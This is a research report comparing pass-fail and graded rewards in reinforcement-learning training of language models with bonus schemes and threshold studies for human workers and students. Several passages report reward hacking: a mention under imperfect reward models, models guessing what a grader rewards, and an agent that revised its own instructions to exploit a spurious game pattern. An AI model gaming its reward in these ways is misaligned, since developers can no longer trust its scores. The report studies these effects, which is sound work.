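The mix of tests can also distort the ranking. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined TACO, a collection of programming problems, and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs sampled from the model Qwen3-8B passed it. In 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy before training began. If a problem has eight tests that 90% of programs pass and two that only 10% pass, the average score is 0.74. A program that passes all eight easy tests and neither hard one scores 0.8, so training reinforces it. A program that passes six easy tests and one hard one scores 0.7, so training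 discourages it, even though it passed a test that 90% of programs fail.

Wang and colleagues blame this on the easy tests' large contribution to the group average, but that can't be the whole explanation. A test that every program passes raises all the rewards equally, so its effect disappears when training subtracts the average. The problem must come from tests that most programs pass but some fail, which together outweigh the hard tests because there are more of them. The proposed remedy gives a test less weight if many others have a similar pass rate and more weight if few programs pass it, which makes sense under either explanation.

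### Why good rankings can still teach slowly

A graded reward can rank every answer correctly and still train a model slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a model trained with a reward model improves slowly if the answers it is likely to give all receive similar rewards, however accurate the rankings are. If V is the variance of the reward across those answers, averaged over problems, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer.

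They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models of different accuracy. A stronger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They also tried a reward that ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but squeezed the scores together. Despite its perfect accuracy, this reward improved the model more slowly than less accurate ones that spread the scores out. Across the handful of rewards they compared, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Early on, training with some inaccurate reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. The advantage did not last, because longer training with an imperfect reward model can lead to reward hacking.

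Razin and colleagues used RLOO in this experiment, and their theorem also covers training without division by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a change that shrinks all the scores uniformly, as in the four-program example, but GRPO cannot create differences between equal scores. For a pass-fail reward the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero on problems that the model almost never solves, so the theorem also helps explain why the model learns so little from them. Partial credit can raise the variance on those problems.

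More variance is not always good, though. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that credit for mediocre answers can hold training back for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version of their model, the upward push on an answer equals its probability times its reward's distance above the average. Suppose a model writes a fully correct program 1% of the time, a program that passes 8 of 10 tests 30% of the time, and worthless programs otherwise. Under the graded reward the average is 0.25, and the pushes are

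correct program: 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075

mediocre program: 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.165.

Under a graded reward, the mediocre program gets 22 times the push that the correct one gets, and can take up most of the probability before the correct one becomes much more likely. Once nearly all attempts are the same mediocre program, the rewards barely vary and progress almost stops. Under a pass-fail reward, only the correct program gets a positive push.

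The proof assumes that the answers are unrelated, so practice on the mediocre program teaches the model nothing about the correct one. Shang and colleagues show that the delay may disappear if the two programs are similar enough. The proof also uses the exact average update instead of a sample of attempts, so even a one-in-a-million success contributes something. In real training, such a success would almost never turn up, and the pass-fail reward would give no signal. The theorem therefore leaves out the main advantage of partial credit, although simulations with sampled attempts showed a similar delay.

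Shang and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the pass-fail reward taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. With some unequal pairs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed to learn them from the pass-fail reward. A large difference in starting difficulty therefore suggests that partial credit may fail, but it is not enough to decide which reward to use.

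### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe, in the sense that the best policies for the original task are still the best ones afterwards. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising that state is. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns the extra reward

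F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Any choice of Φ is safe. Without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of extra reward is: for each one, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. Suppose a model edits a program in several steps, and Φ is the share of tests that the program currently passes. The share goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, so each of the two edits adds 0.3 to the reward. Submitting the program ends the task, and the potential of a finished task must be zero, so submitting subtracts 0.6 and the total extra reward is zero. Every other attempt that starts from the same state also gets zero extra reward in total. The model can't gain by breaking a test and repairing it either, because breaking it subtracts as much reward as repairing it adds.

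Partial credit on a final answer leaves out the last step. A program that passes 60% of the tests keeps its 0.6, so different attempts get different totals and the theorem no longer applies. The best policy is still the same if the model can learn to pass every test every time, because full marks are the maximum under both rewards. Otherwise, it can differ. For example, an ambitious approach might pass all the tests 10% of the time and none the rest of the time, while a cautious one always passes 60% of them. The ambitious approach scores higher on average under the pass-fail reward (0.1 versus 0), but the cautious one scores higher under the graded reward (0.6 versus 0.1). Like a model trained on the pass-fail reward, a salesperson far below a bonus threshold has reason to prefer a gamble to a steady result.

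Potential-based rewards add the same total to every attempt at a problem, so group-relative training removes them when it subtracts the group's average. They can speed up learning only if the method credits each step separately. The theorem also covers only which policy is best, and training may take a very long time to reach that policy. Shang and colleagues found that a reward that changes how policies rank can still speed up training, and one that preserves the ranking can slow it down.

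### Whether feedback on every step is worth having

Rewarding individual steps is different from using a graded reward, since a step can be marked pass or fail and a final answer can receive a graded score. But both give the model more feedback than one pass or fail per attempt, and theorists have asked how much the extra feedback helps.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from two versions of a fixed collection of past attempts. One version records a reward for each step and the other only the total. They prove that the totals are nearly as good, in that any increase in the data required is at most polynomial in the number of steps. The learner can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals and train on those. Errors in these step rewards can cancel out within an attempt, with one step scored too high and another too low, but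 they show up in the totals if many attempts pass through the same state and then continue differently.

That argument depends on attempts sharing states. When a language model writes one token at a time, its state is the entire text so far, so two attempts rarely share a state for long. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states then amounts to covering whole answers, which can take exponentially more data. The theorem shows that feedback on totals is not inherently much worse, but it gives little assurance about ordinary token-by-token training.

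*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that collect their own data as they learn. Under a similar condition on coverage, totals are again almost as good as step rewards. Without that condition, they can be much worse. In a family of two-step tasks that the paper constructs, where the reward depends on d features, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with feedback on each step but exponentially in d with only the total.

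Jia and colleagues show how to build step rewards from final results, for cases where step rewards are useful. The reward for each step is the change it makes in the average final reward that a fixed policy would go on to earn. Any fixed policy works, and maximizing these step rewards leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward. This fits the shaping theorem, with the expected final reward as the potential. Using the expected final reward itself as the step reward, instead of the change in it, can lead to a worse policy.

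Estimating those changes takes a lot of computation, however. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. The share of correct endings measured how promising the solution was at that point. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with these step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with pass-fail GRPO. But the extra endings used 91% of all the tokens generated. With an equal token budget, pass-fail training made 584 updates, compared with 50 for step rewards, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one ending per cut instead of four narrowed the gap at equal tokens to 6.8 points.

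Singh and colleagues had more success keeping the pass-fail reward and choosing better problems. A small predictor estimated the model's chance p of solving each candidate problem, and training mostly used the problems with p closest to one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. With the same number of tokens, this beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling the initial learning rate without selecting problems came within half a point of the same result.

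## How far a trained model resembles a paid worker

A salesperson who hears about a new bonus can start making more calls the same day. A language model's prompt during training normally contains only the problem, and the reward affects the model through an update after it has answered. If the developer doubles the reward for correct programs, the model's behavior doesn't change until it has written some programs and a verifier has scored them.

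The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes from this that reward is not a payment the model comes to value. On this view, rewarding a model for picking up trash builds routines for recognizing and collecting trash, and the model need not care about the reward. In the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant objects that meta-learning undermines this conclusion, even for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. In meta-learning, training on many tasks produces a model that also learns while it works. Such a model might work out what its grader is likely to reward and write for that. It could do so without valuing reward, since training reinforces whatever scores well, including good guesses about the grader.

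Workers also dislike effort, and stop adding more when the extra pay no longer makes up for it. A pass-fail reward deducts nothing for effort, so if longer answers are correct slightly more often, training can keep lengthening them unless the developer penalizes length. The common penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to changes in either direction, so it discourages a shift toward less effort just as much as a shift toward more.

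The size of a bonus matters to a worker, but it has no effect in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. The enormous penalties in Mirrlees's contract would therefore achieve nothing here. Only the reward's overall scale cancels, so the relative weights of its parts still matter, such as Magistral's 0.1 for formatting and 0.9 for correctness.

Finally, a worker can quit, so an employer who offers a risky bonus has to pay enough on average to keep people in the job. This is one of the main arguments against bonuses. A model in training can't leave, so a developer can set a pass mark that 99% of attempts miss without compensating anyone. However, the developer still spends computing time on all the groups of attempts that produce no update.

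### The term the two formulas share

Despite these differences, worker and model both respond only where a change in behaviour changes the expected reward. For the worker, an extra unit of effort raises expected pay by B · f(T − e), where f is the density of luck at the bar. For the model, describe the success rate p by its log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z then raises the expected pass-fail reward at the rate

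dp/dz = p(1 − p),

which is also the variance of the reward. If luck follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal one, the two terms are the same function: the density at the bar is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the worker's chance of earning the bonus. With normal luck they are still close. The table gives the strength of the push as a percentage of its strength at an even chance of success.

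| Chance of success | Worker, normal luck | Training without division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 44 | 36 | 60 |
| 1% | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 |

The worker and the model differ over time, because the worker's formula gives a level of effort while the model's gives a speed of change. If training without the division follows the exact average update and adjusts only z, reaching a 50% success rate takes about 8 times as long from 1% as from 10%, and 76 times as long from 0.1%. The model still reaches 50%, because its updates accumulate. A worker with a 1% chance of the bonus faces the same weak incentive every month and, unless practice helps, puts in the same low effort. A low starting success rate is a bigger obstacle in real training than in this calculation, since a model that hardly ever succeeds produces few successes to reinforce.

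A larger bonus, by contrast, can lead a worker to jump straight to a much higher level of effort. In the earlier example with the bar at 3, raising the bonus from 2 to 10 moved the best choice of effort from almost nothing to about 3.5. The worker could see that a lot of effort would be worthwhile even though a little would not. Training cannot reinforce a way of working that the model never tries, so a bigger reward will not help a model reach a bar far above its current performance.

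### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to an employment contract. The agent is an AI system, the principal is its designer, and a complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every situation. Economists hold that people can almost never write complete contracts, because they can't foresee every case, drafting is expensive, or a court couldn't verify the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are misspecified just as routinely, for similar reasons.

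"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes as its main example a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase. Breaking it might lead to a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment, and the worker treats these as implied terms of the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need to draw on norms from outside the reward.

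"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that an AI's goal conflicts with its designer's as soon as the written reward departs from what the designer meant. This can happen even though the designer chooses the AI's goal, whereas human agents arrive with goals of their own. The paper follows Holmstrom and Milgrom in advising designers to weaken the reward for an easily measured task when it crowds out something that is hard to measure. For instance, a self-driving car might need less reward for speed if it is also to be considerate to other drivers.

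That advice probably carries over, but the mechanism is different. The salesperson neglects the firm's reputation because time is limited. A model doesn't have to divide its time between tasks, and its unmeasured qualities suffer when the highest-scoring answers happen to be worse in other respects. The vase example also fits a robot that knows only its reward better than it fits a language model, which has been trained on human writing containing many implied terms before reinforcement learning starts.

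The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer. The 2025 paper describes the specific implications as underexplored, however.

### The best reward for a model that resists change

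Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, turn the analogy into an optimization problem. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The leader provides the reward model and wants the user to get good answers. The follower is the language model, which maximizes

average reward − β · (divergence from the starting model).

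The divergence penalty plays the same role as the burden of effort in contract theory. The model does best by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

The leader doesn't have to use the user's true scores as rewards, and often shouldn't. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, using these values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

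If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum B, the best reward is pass-fail. It gives B to every answer whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average true value of the model's answers under that same reward. Rewarding a below-average answer makes the model more likely to produce it, while giving an above-average answer less than B raises its probability less than the limit allows.

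Suppose a model writes a useless program 50% of the time, one that passes half the tests 40% of the time, and a correct one 10% of the time, and that these programs have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If B/β is 3, rewarding only correct programs gives an average value of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for a graded reward equal to B times the value. If B/β is 1, rewarding only correct programs gives 0.40, and the graded reward gives 0.42. Because the reward is weaker, the best scheme lowers the bar and gives half-correct programs the full reward too, which raises the average to 0.44.

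This resembles Innes's result that a worker with limited liability should get everything above a bar and nothing below, and the paper likens its bounds on reward to limited liability. But Innes's employer wants the most effort for the money, while the provider of a reward model spends nothing on rewards. The theorem assumes that the model finds its exact best response, so it leaves out the main advantage of partial credit, as does the theorem by Shang and colleagues.

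The experiments don't settle the matter for training either, because Wang and colleagues steered fixed models while the models wrote their answers. They mostly used a smoothed bar, which is a graded reward that rises most steeply near the bar, because tiny differences in score can flip the result with a sharp one. With Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, the average user score was 2.95 without steering, 3.26 with the original scores as the reward and 3.40 with the reshaped ones. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the reshaped version better than or tied with ordinary steering in 67% of comparisons.

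### Paying whoever runs the model

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) defines the agent as a business or program that runs language models for a customer. The customer sees how accurate the answers are, but not which model produced them or how many tokens it used. This agent has real costs, so ordinary contract theory applies to it more directly than to training.

The agent receives a share α of the value of accuracy and pays c per token. Accuracy from x tokens is M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's ceiling and k measures how fast it gets there, so each further token helps less. The agent's best budget is

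x = (1/k) · ln(αMk/c),

or zero if α is below c/(Mk). Even a fully graded contract therefore draws no effort when the share is too small. Reasoning models make this worse, because they may use hundreds of tokens before they can answer anything, and the share has to cover those as well.

As the share rises, the agent may also switch to a better and more expensive model. Choosing between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the agent is predicted to switch at a share of 0.367 on a set of mathematics problems. With the paper's fitted values, the switch lowers the budget from about 690 tokens to 590 and raises expected accuracy from 47% to 70%. The customer gets much more for the money even though the token count drops, so tokens are a poor measure of effort when the agent can change models.

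Simple learning algorithms found similar switching points by trial and error, 0.409 in this case. Sreenivas and Larson then had three large language models make the decisions, giving each the prices, the objective and the results of its last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but they budgeted fewer tokens than the formula recommends. The study considers only linear contracts, which pay a share of the value with or without a fixed sum, so it can't show whether a bonus at a threshold would have worked better.

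### Models that read about a payoff in the prompt

Like a worker, a trained model can read about a reward before it acts, but reading the offer does not update the model, and normally nobody pays it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, promised five models a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer, a pass-fail reward. They asked 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each. Neither the tips nor various threats had a meaningful overall effect, although accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a newer experiment had a similar result. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found no detectable effect of incentive wording in 240 runs with two models (p = 0.62). Giving the models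 more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

Payoffs in the prompt can matter more when they bear on which action to choose. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o responded little to incentives in economic games, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff.

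*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which a model can either answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or forgo those points and spend more to help its partner by discovering a hazard the partner faces. In one version, the partner follows a script and helping always makes the team succeed, so the model gains from helping only if its share of the team's reward exceeds the total points it gives up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 0.05 below that total, helped 69% of the time when the two were equal, and always helped when its share was 0.05 above. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so lost it points, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

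This generosity depended on the setting. When models played both roles and had to complete every step themselves, Fable 5 acquired the information 56% of the time when it was free and only 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. We therefore can't predict how much effort a model will make just from knowing its payoffs and that it understands them.

Malenfant also let models revise their own instructions between rounds to raise the game's score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the model went from paying for information at 51% of opportunities to 0.3%. The revised instructions relied on the most valuable-looking option always being the dangerous one. Removing that pattern from the game cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero.

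## Studies of workers and students under pass-fail and graded rewards

A person below a performance threshold can work harder or choose a riskier method. A student, for example, can study longer, or skip half the syllabus and learn the other half thoroughly. Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues (2026), in *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking*, model the two choices together and test the model on more than a thousand people.

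### Securing the bar, gambling on it or giving up

In the model, a person puts a share α of their effort e into a risky method and the rest into a safe one. A unit of effort yields one unit of output with the safe method. With the risky method it yields 1 + R or 1 − r, depending on a fair coin toss. Total output is therefore

good luck: e(1 + αR)

bad luck: e(1 − αr).

Reaching the bar Y adds a bonus to the person's output, and missing it subtracts a penalty. In the paper's worked example, R is 1.4, r is 0.8, and the bonus and penalty are 100 each. Each further unit of output is worth less than the last, and each further unit of effort is more burdensome. Solving the example for several bars gives the following choices.

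| Bar | Best plan | Effort | Share put into the risky method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 312 | 54% |
| 150 | Reach the bar whatever happens | 279 | 58% |
| 300 | Reach the bar whatever happens | 336 | 13% |
| 500 | Reach the bar whatever happens | 500 | 0% |
| 510 | Reach the bar only with good luck | 348 | 33% |
| 970 | Reach the bar only with good luck | 468 | 77% |
| 1,000 | Give up | 360 | 39% |

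The person makes sure of passing when the bar is 501 or lower, takes a risk to pass when it is above 501 but no higher than 981, and gives up when it is higher still. Raising the bar just past 501 cuts the person's effort by almost a third and leads them to return to the risky method.

Risk falls and then rises because it affects the required effort differently under the two plans. Someone who wants to be sure of reaching the bar, Y, needs an effort of Y/(1 − 0.8α), where α is the share of effort put into the risky method. At a bar of 500, that is 500 with the safe method alone, but 543 with a tenth of the effort in the risky one. Effort and risk are then complements, since more risk calls for more effort, so even a person who doesn't mind risk has a reason to avoid it. Someone who is content to reach the bar only with good luck needs an effort of Y/(1 + 1.4α), so risk becomes a substitute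 for effort. At a bar of 800, the required effort is 471 with half of it in the risky method and 333 with all of it there.

A very low bar reduces effort, as the row for 150 shows. The person collects the bonus anyway, and someone who already has an extra 100 gains less from producing more. Economists call this an income effect. It also works in reverse, so a person who has given up on reaching the bar and expects to lose 100 works harder than they would with no bar.

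### How 1,092 people responded to a bonus

In April 2021, Campos-Mercade and colleagues recruited 1,092 UK residents online for an experiment. The task was to count the zeros in ten-by-ten grids of digits, which is tedious and takes about 25 seconds per grid. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw a pay scheme and chose how many grids they would do under it, from 0 to 100. The computer then picked one round at random, and participants had to do the number of grids they had chosen in it.

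The basic pay was £0.10 per grid. Most rounds added a £3 bonus for earning at least £2, £4, £8 or £10 from the grids, which took 20, 40, 80 or 100 grids at the basic rate. In some rounds, participants could exchange the £0.10 for a coin toss between £0.20 and a lower rate of £0.05, £0.025 or nothing. A participant who won the toss could reach the £8 threshold with 40 grids instead of 80. Unlike in the model, there was no penalty for missing the threshold.

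A bar of 40 grids is high for someone who would normally do 10 and low for someone who would normally do 90. The researchers therefore announced in advance that their main test would use the people who chose between 40 and 80 grids at the plain piece rate. Among these 201 people, bars of 20 and 40 reduced effort by 5.0 grids on average and had no detectable effect on how often they gambled. Bars of 80 and 100 raised effort by 3.6 grids and the share who gambled by 8.6 percentage points. Averaged over all four bars, the share who gambled rose by about 4 percentage points, but the change in effort was close to zero because the drop under low bars offset the rise under high ones.

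The response to the high bars was small considering how much money was at stake. Someone who would normally do 50 grids could earn another £3 in piece-rate pay and a £3 bonus by doing 80, so the bonus doubled the pay for the extra 30 grids. Many people declined the offer or tried to get the bonus with half the work.

When the researchers sorted all 1,092 participants by how many grids they chose to do at the plain piece rate, low bonus thresholds had opposite effects at the two ends of the range. People who had chosen fewer than 20 grids did many more with a threshold of 20, and more again with a threshold of 40. Raising the threshold further to 80 or 100 slightly reduced their average effort, probably because many stopped trying for the bonus. People who had chosen 60 or more did fewer grids with a threshold of 20 or 40 than with none, and thresholds of 80 and 100 only brought them back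 to their usual level. The first group had to do extra work to earn the £3, while the second group got it for work they would have done anyway, which made another £0.10 per grid less attractive. Some may also have taken a low threshold as a hint about how much work was enough, but the experiment can't separate this from the income effect.

Sorting people by a single choice can create a false pattern, because someone who picked an unusually low number once will probably pick a higher one next time. Campos-Mercade and colleagues reduce this problem by taking their baseline from other rounds without a bar instead of the round they used for sorting.

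Gambling increased most among people whose usual effort was somewhat below the bar. When people gambled, they often chose exactly 40 grids for the £8 bar and 50 for the £10 bar, the smallest numbers that could reach it. Among people who secured the bar, effort and gambling rose together, with a correlation of 0.18. Among those who would reach it only with good luck, the correlation was −0.04, which is tiny but has the sign the model predicts. Better evidence that people substitute gambling for effort comes from the rounds with no gamble on offer, where bars of 80 and 100 produced more effort than any round where people could gamble.

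Because every participant faced every scheme, the experiment is good for showing what happens when an employer adds a bonus to a piece rate. It does not compare a bonus with a piece rate that costs the same, and no treatment pays only for reaching the bar. Participants also knew exactly how many grids each bar required. Most workers and students don't know how much effort they will need, so the model's sharp jumps should be smoother for them.

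### Piece rates in place of hourly pay

Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) is the best-known field study of piece rates. Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate in the mid-1990s. Output per worker rose by about 44%. Lazear tracked individual installers through the change and found that about half the gain came from the same people installing more windscreens. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since a piece rate makes the job more attractive to fast workers.

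In Lazear's analysis, an installer on hourly pay had to meet a minimum standard to keep the job and got nothing extra for exceeding it. In this report's terms, the hourly wage was a pass-fail reward with a low bar, which most of the staff could clear easily. The theory predicts that workers in that position will ease off, and that fast workers will respond most when they start being paid for each extra unit. The new scheme also had a floor. Installers whose piece-rate earnings fell short of a guaranteed wage received the guarantee, so those far below that level still had little reason to speed up.

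Safelite introduced the piece rate at different times in different places, so Lazear could separate its effect from that of good and bad months. The job was unusually well suited to piece rates because a computer system already counted the windscreens and installers had to fix their own faulty work, which discouraged rushing. The 44% gain is therefore a poor guide to jobs where quality is hard to check. The study also does not show how Safelite's workers would have responded to a bonus for reaching a demanding threshold.

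### Sales that move across a deadline

Contract theory predicts that people whose pay depends on reaching a target in each period will shift work between periods. Paul Oyer looked for this in the accounts of American manufacturers in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998). Many salespeople and managers have annual targets that follow the company's financial year. Because companies end their financial years in different months, Oyer could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the start of the next.

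The year-end peak in sales appears across many companies, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one employer. But Oyer did not observe individual contracts or sales. The peak could come from extra effort, which clearly benefits the employer, or from discounts or orders that salespeople pulled forward, which may not.

Ian Larkin's *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014) examines individual deals at a large seller of business software. The company paid graded commissions, but the rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter, and that total reset to zero each quarter. Suppose the commission is 2% on the first €100,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on everything above that. A salesperson with two €100,000 deals earns €4,000 by closing them in separate quarters and €12,000 by closing both in the same one. If the second customer needs a 20% discount to sign early, the salesperson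 still earns €10,000, while the company loses €20,000 in revenue.

Larkin found that salespeople timed their deals to increase their pay and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them well. The mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. The reward did not depend on a single threshold, so the study is evidence against any scheme that becomes steeper and then resets, not only pass-fail bonuses. The evidence comes from one company with large, negotiable deals, and a shop assistant has far less control over when customers buy.

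### False claims near a target

Workers who report their own results can also reach a target by lying. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, tested this with 158 business and economics students at a Canadian university. In each of seven paid rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters. One group received a piece rate of $0.40 per word. A second received $3.60 for each round in which a student made at least nine words, the same amount nine words would earn at the piece rate. The third played a tournament that paid $3.60 for each round in which a student performed at or above the 85th percentile of the session.

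Another student marked each workbook using a word list and a dictionary. The workbook then went back to its owner, who could overrule the marks and wrote down the final totals for payment. Nobody checked these claims at the time, but each workbook ended with a unique set of letters, so the researchers could later match the anonymous claims with the actual words.

| Average per student over seven rounds | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
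|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Falsely claimed words | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students with at least one false claim | 33% | 54% | 32% |

Students did about the same amount of real work under all three schemes, with no statistically significant differences, but they claimed nearly three times as many false words under the target as under the piece rate. A student with eight words gained $3.60 from one false word under the target, but only $0.40 under the piece rate. Students were more likely to cheat when they were closer to the target, and in the researchers' statistical model each word closer multiplied the odds of cheating by about 4.4.

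Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes, since about a quarter of those in the target group earned the student no money, for instance because they raised a total from seven to eight. Excluding these claims, the target group still made 0.50 false claims per round in which cheating could earn money, compared with 0.18 for the piece-rate group. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

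A piece rate sets no limit on how much a lie can earn. One student in the piece-rate group claimed 38 false words, 48% of all false claims in that group. In the target group, the student with the most false claims accounted for 13%. The target thus tempted more people to lie by enough to benefit, while the piece rate let one person lie on a large scale. Cadsby and colleagues therefore suggest randomly auditing people who claim to have reached a target, and auditing unusually high claims under a piece rate.

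The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers set the target at nine words because only about the top 15% had reached that in a trial. An honest student could therefore expect to earn around $4 from seven rounds with the target, compared with about $17 at the piece rate. Some of the cheating may have been a response to low pay rather than to the target itself. Each scheme also had only one session, so anything unusual about that session would look like an effect of the scheme.

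The study is much better evidence about lying than about effort. A one-minute word game leaves little room to slack, and the students might have played just as hard for a fixed fee, so the study only weakly supports the conclusion that the target got the same work for a quarter of the money.

### Letter grades and certificates in Swedish schools

Jalava, Joensen and Pellas (2014), in *Grades and Rank*, compared several ways of rewarding pupils without money. They gave a ten-minute mathematics test to 1,045 sixth graders, most of them about 12 years old, in 47 classes around Stockholm. The pupils did not know about the test in advance, so a reward could change how hard they tried on the day but not how much they had studied. The test was worth 22 points. Within each class, chance decided which of five notes a pupil found at the top of the page:

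- The control group learned only the maximum score.
- Some pupils would receive a grade from A to F, and saw the number of points that each grade required.
- Others would receive a certificate if they scored at least 18.
- Others would get an A if they were among the three best in the class.
- The rest would get a prize, which turned out to be a refillable pencil, if they were among the three best.

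The certificate and the A–F scale allow a close comparison of pass-fail and graded rewards because the certificate and a B both required 18 points. None of the four rewards raised average scores by a statistically significant amount across the whole sample. But the certificate increased the share of pupils who scored above the median, and the share in the top quarter, by 7 to 8 percentage points each. This suggests that it mainly encouraged pupils who could reach 18 points with some extra effort.

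Results differed sharply between the study's two waves. The 378 pupils who took the test in April, near the end of the sixth grade, improved by about a third of a standard deviation with the certificate and by almost half with the prize. The A for the top three also helped, but A–F grades had no significant effect on the average score. The other 667 pupils took the same test in August or September, when some teachers had not yet covered all the material. None of the rewards raised their average score, and pupils offered a reward were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to score in the lowest tenth. Jalava and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reward encourages pupils who have a realistic chance of earning it and leads weaker ones to give up.

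That explanation fits the other evidence on distance from a threshold, but the timing of the test was not random. The pupils tested in autumn were from a different year group, and some had new classmates. Competing to be in the top three had much less effect in classes with new classmates, particularly on girls, perhaps because pupils could not judge their chances.

The study is also weaker evidence against letter grades than it may seem. Finding a significant effect for one reward but not for another does not establish that their effects differ. Among girls in the April wave, A–F grades raised the share who scored above the median by about 25 percentage points. The researchers also compared four rewards across two waves, for boys and girls, and at several points in the score distribution, so some of the differences they found are probably due to chance. The rewards for the top three worked,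 which fits the theory that scarce top grades motivate pupils who care about rank, but pupils earned those rewards by beating classmates rather than by meeting a fixed standard.

### First-semester courses without letter grades

Unlike a letter grade on a ten-minute test, one on a university transcript can affect a career. In autumn 2014, Wellesley College in Massachusetts made all courses pass-fail for students in their first semester. Instructors still recorded letter grades privately, so Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana could use the same measure to compare performance before and after the change. In *Making the (Letter) Grade* (2022), they find that these grades fell by 0.13 grade points, or 23% of a standard deviation.

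Butcher and colleagues conclude that lower effort probably explains the drop in grades, and that changes in courses or teachers do not. Students did move into science and mathematics courses, which tend to have stricter grading. This was one of the hopes behind such policies, since a student who can't damage their average has less to lose by trying a hard subject. But the students who tried more science in their first semester did not take more of it later.

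The study compares students who arrived just before the change with those who arrived just after, so another change at the college in the same year could distort the result. It also infers effort from grades rather than observing study time. However, the hidden letter grades preserve a detailed measure of performance, which most studies of this kind lose when the graded reward is removed.

### The American medical licensing exam

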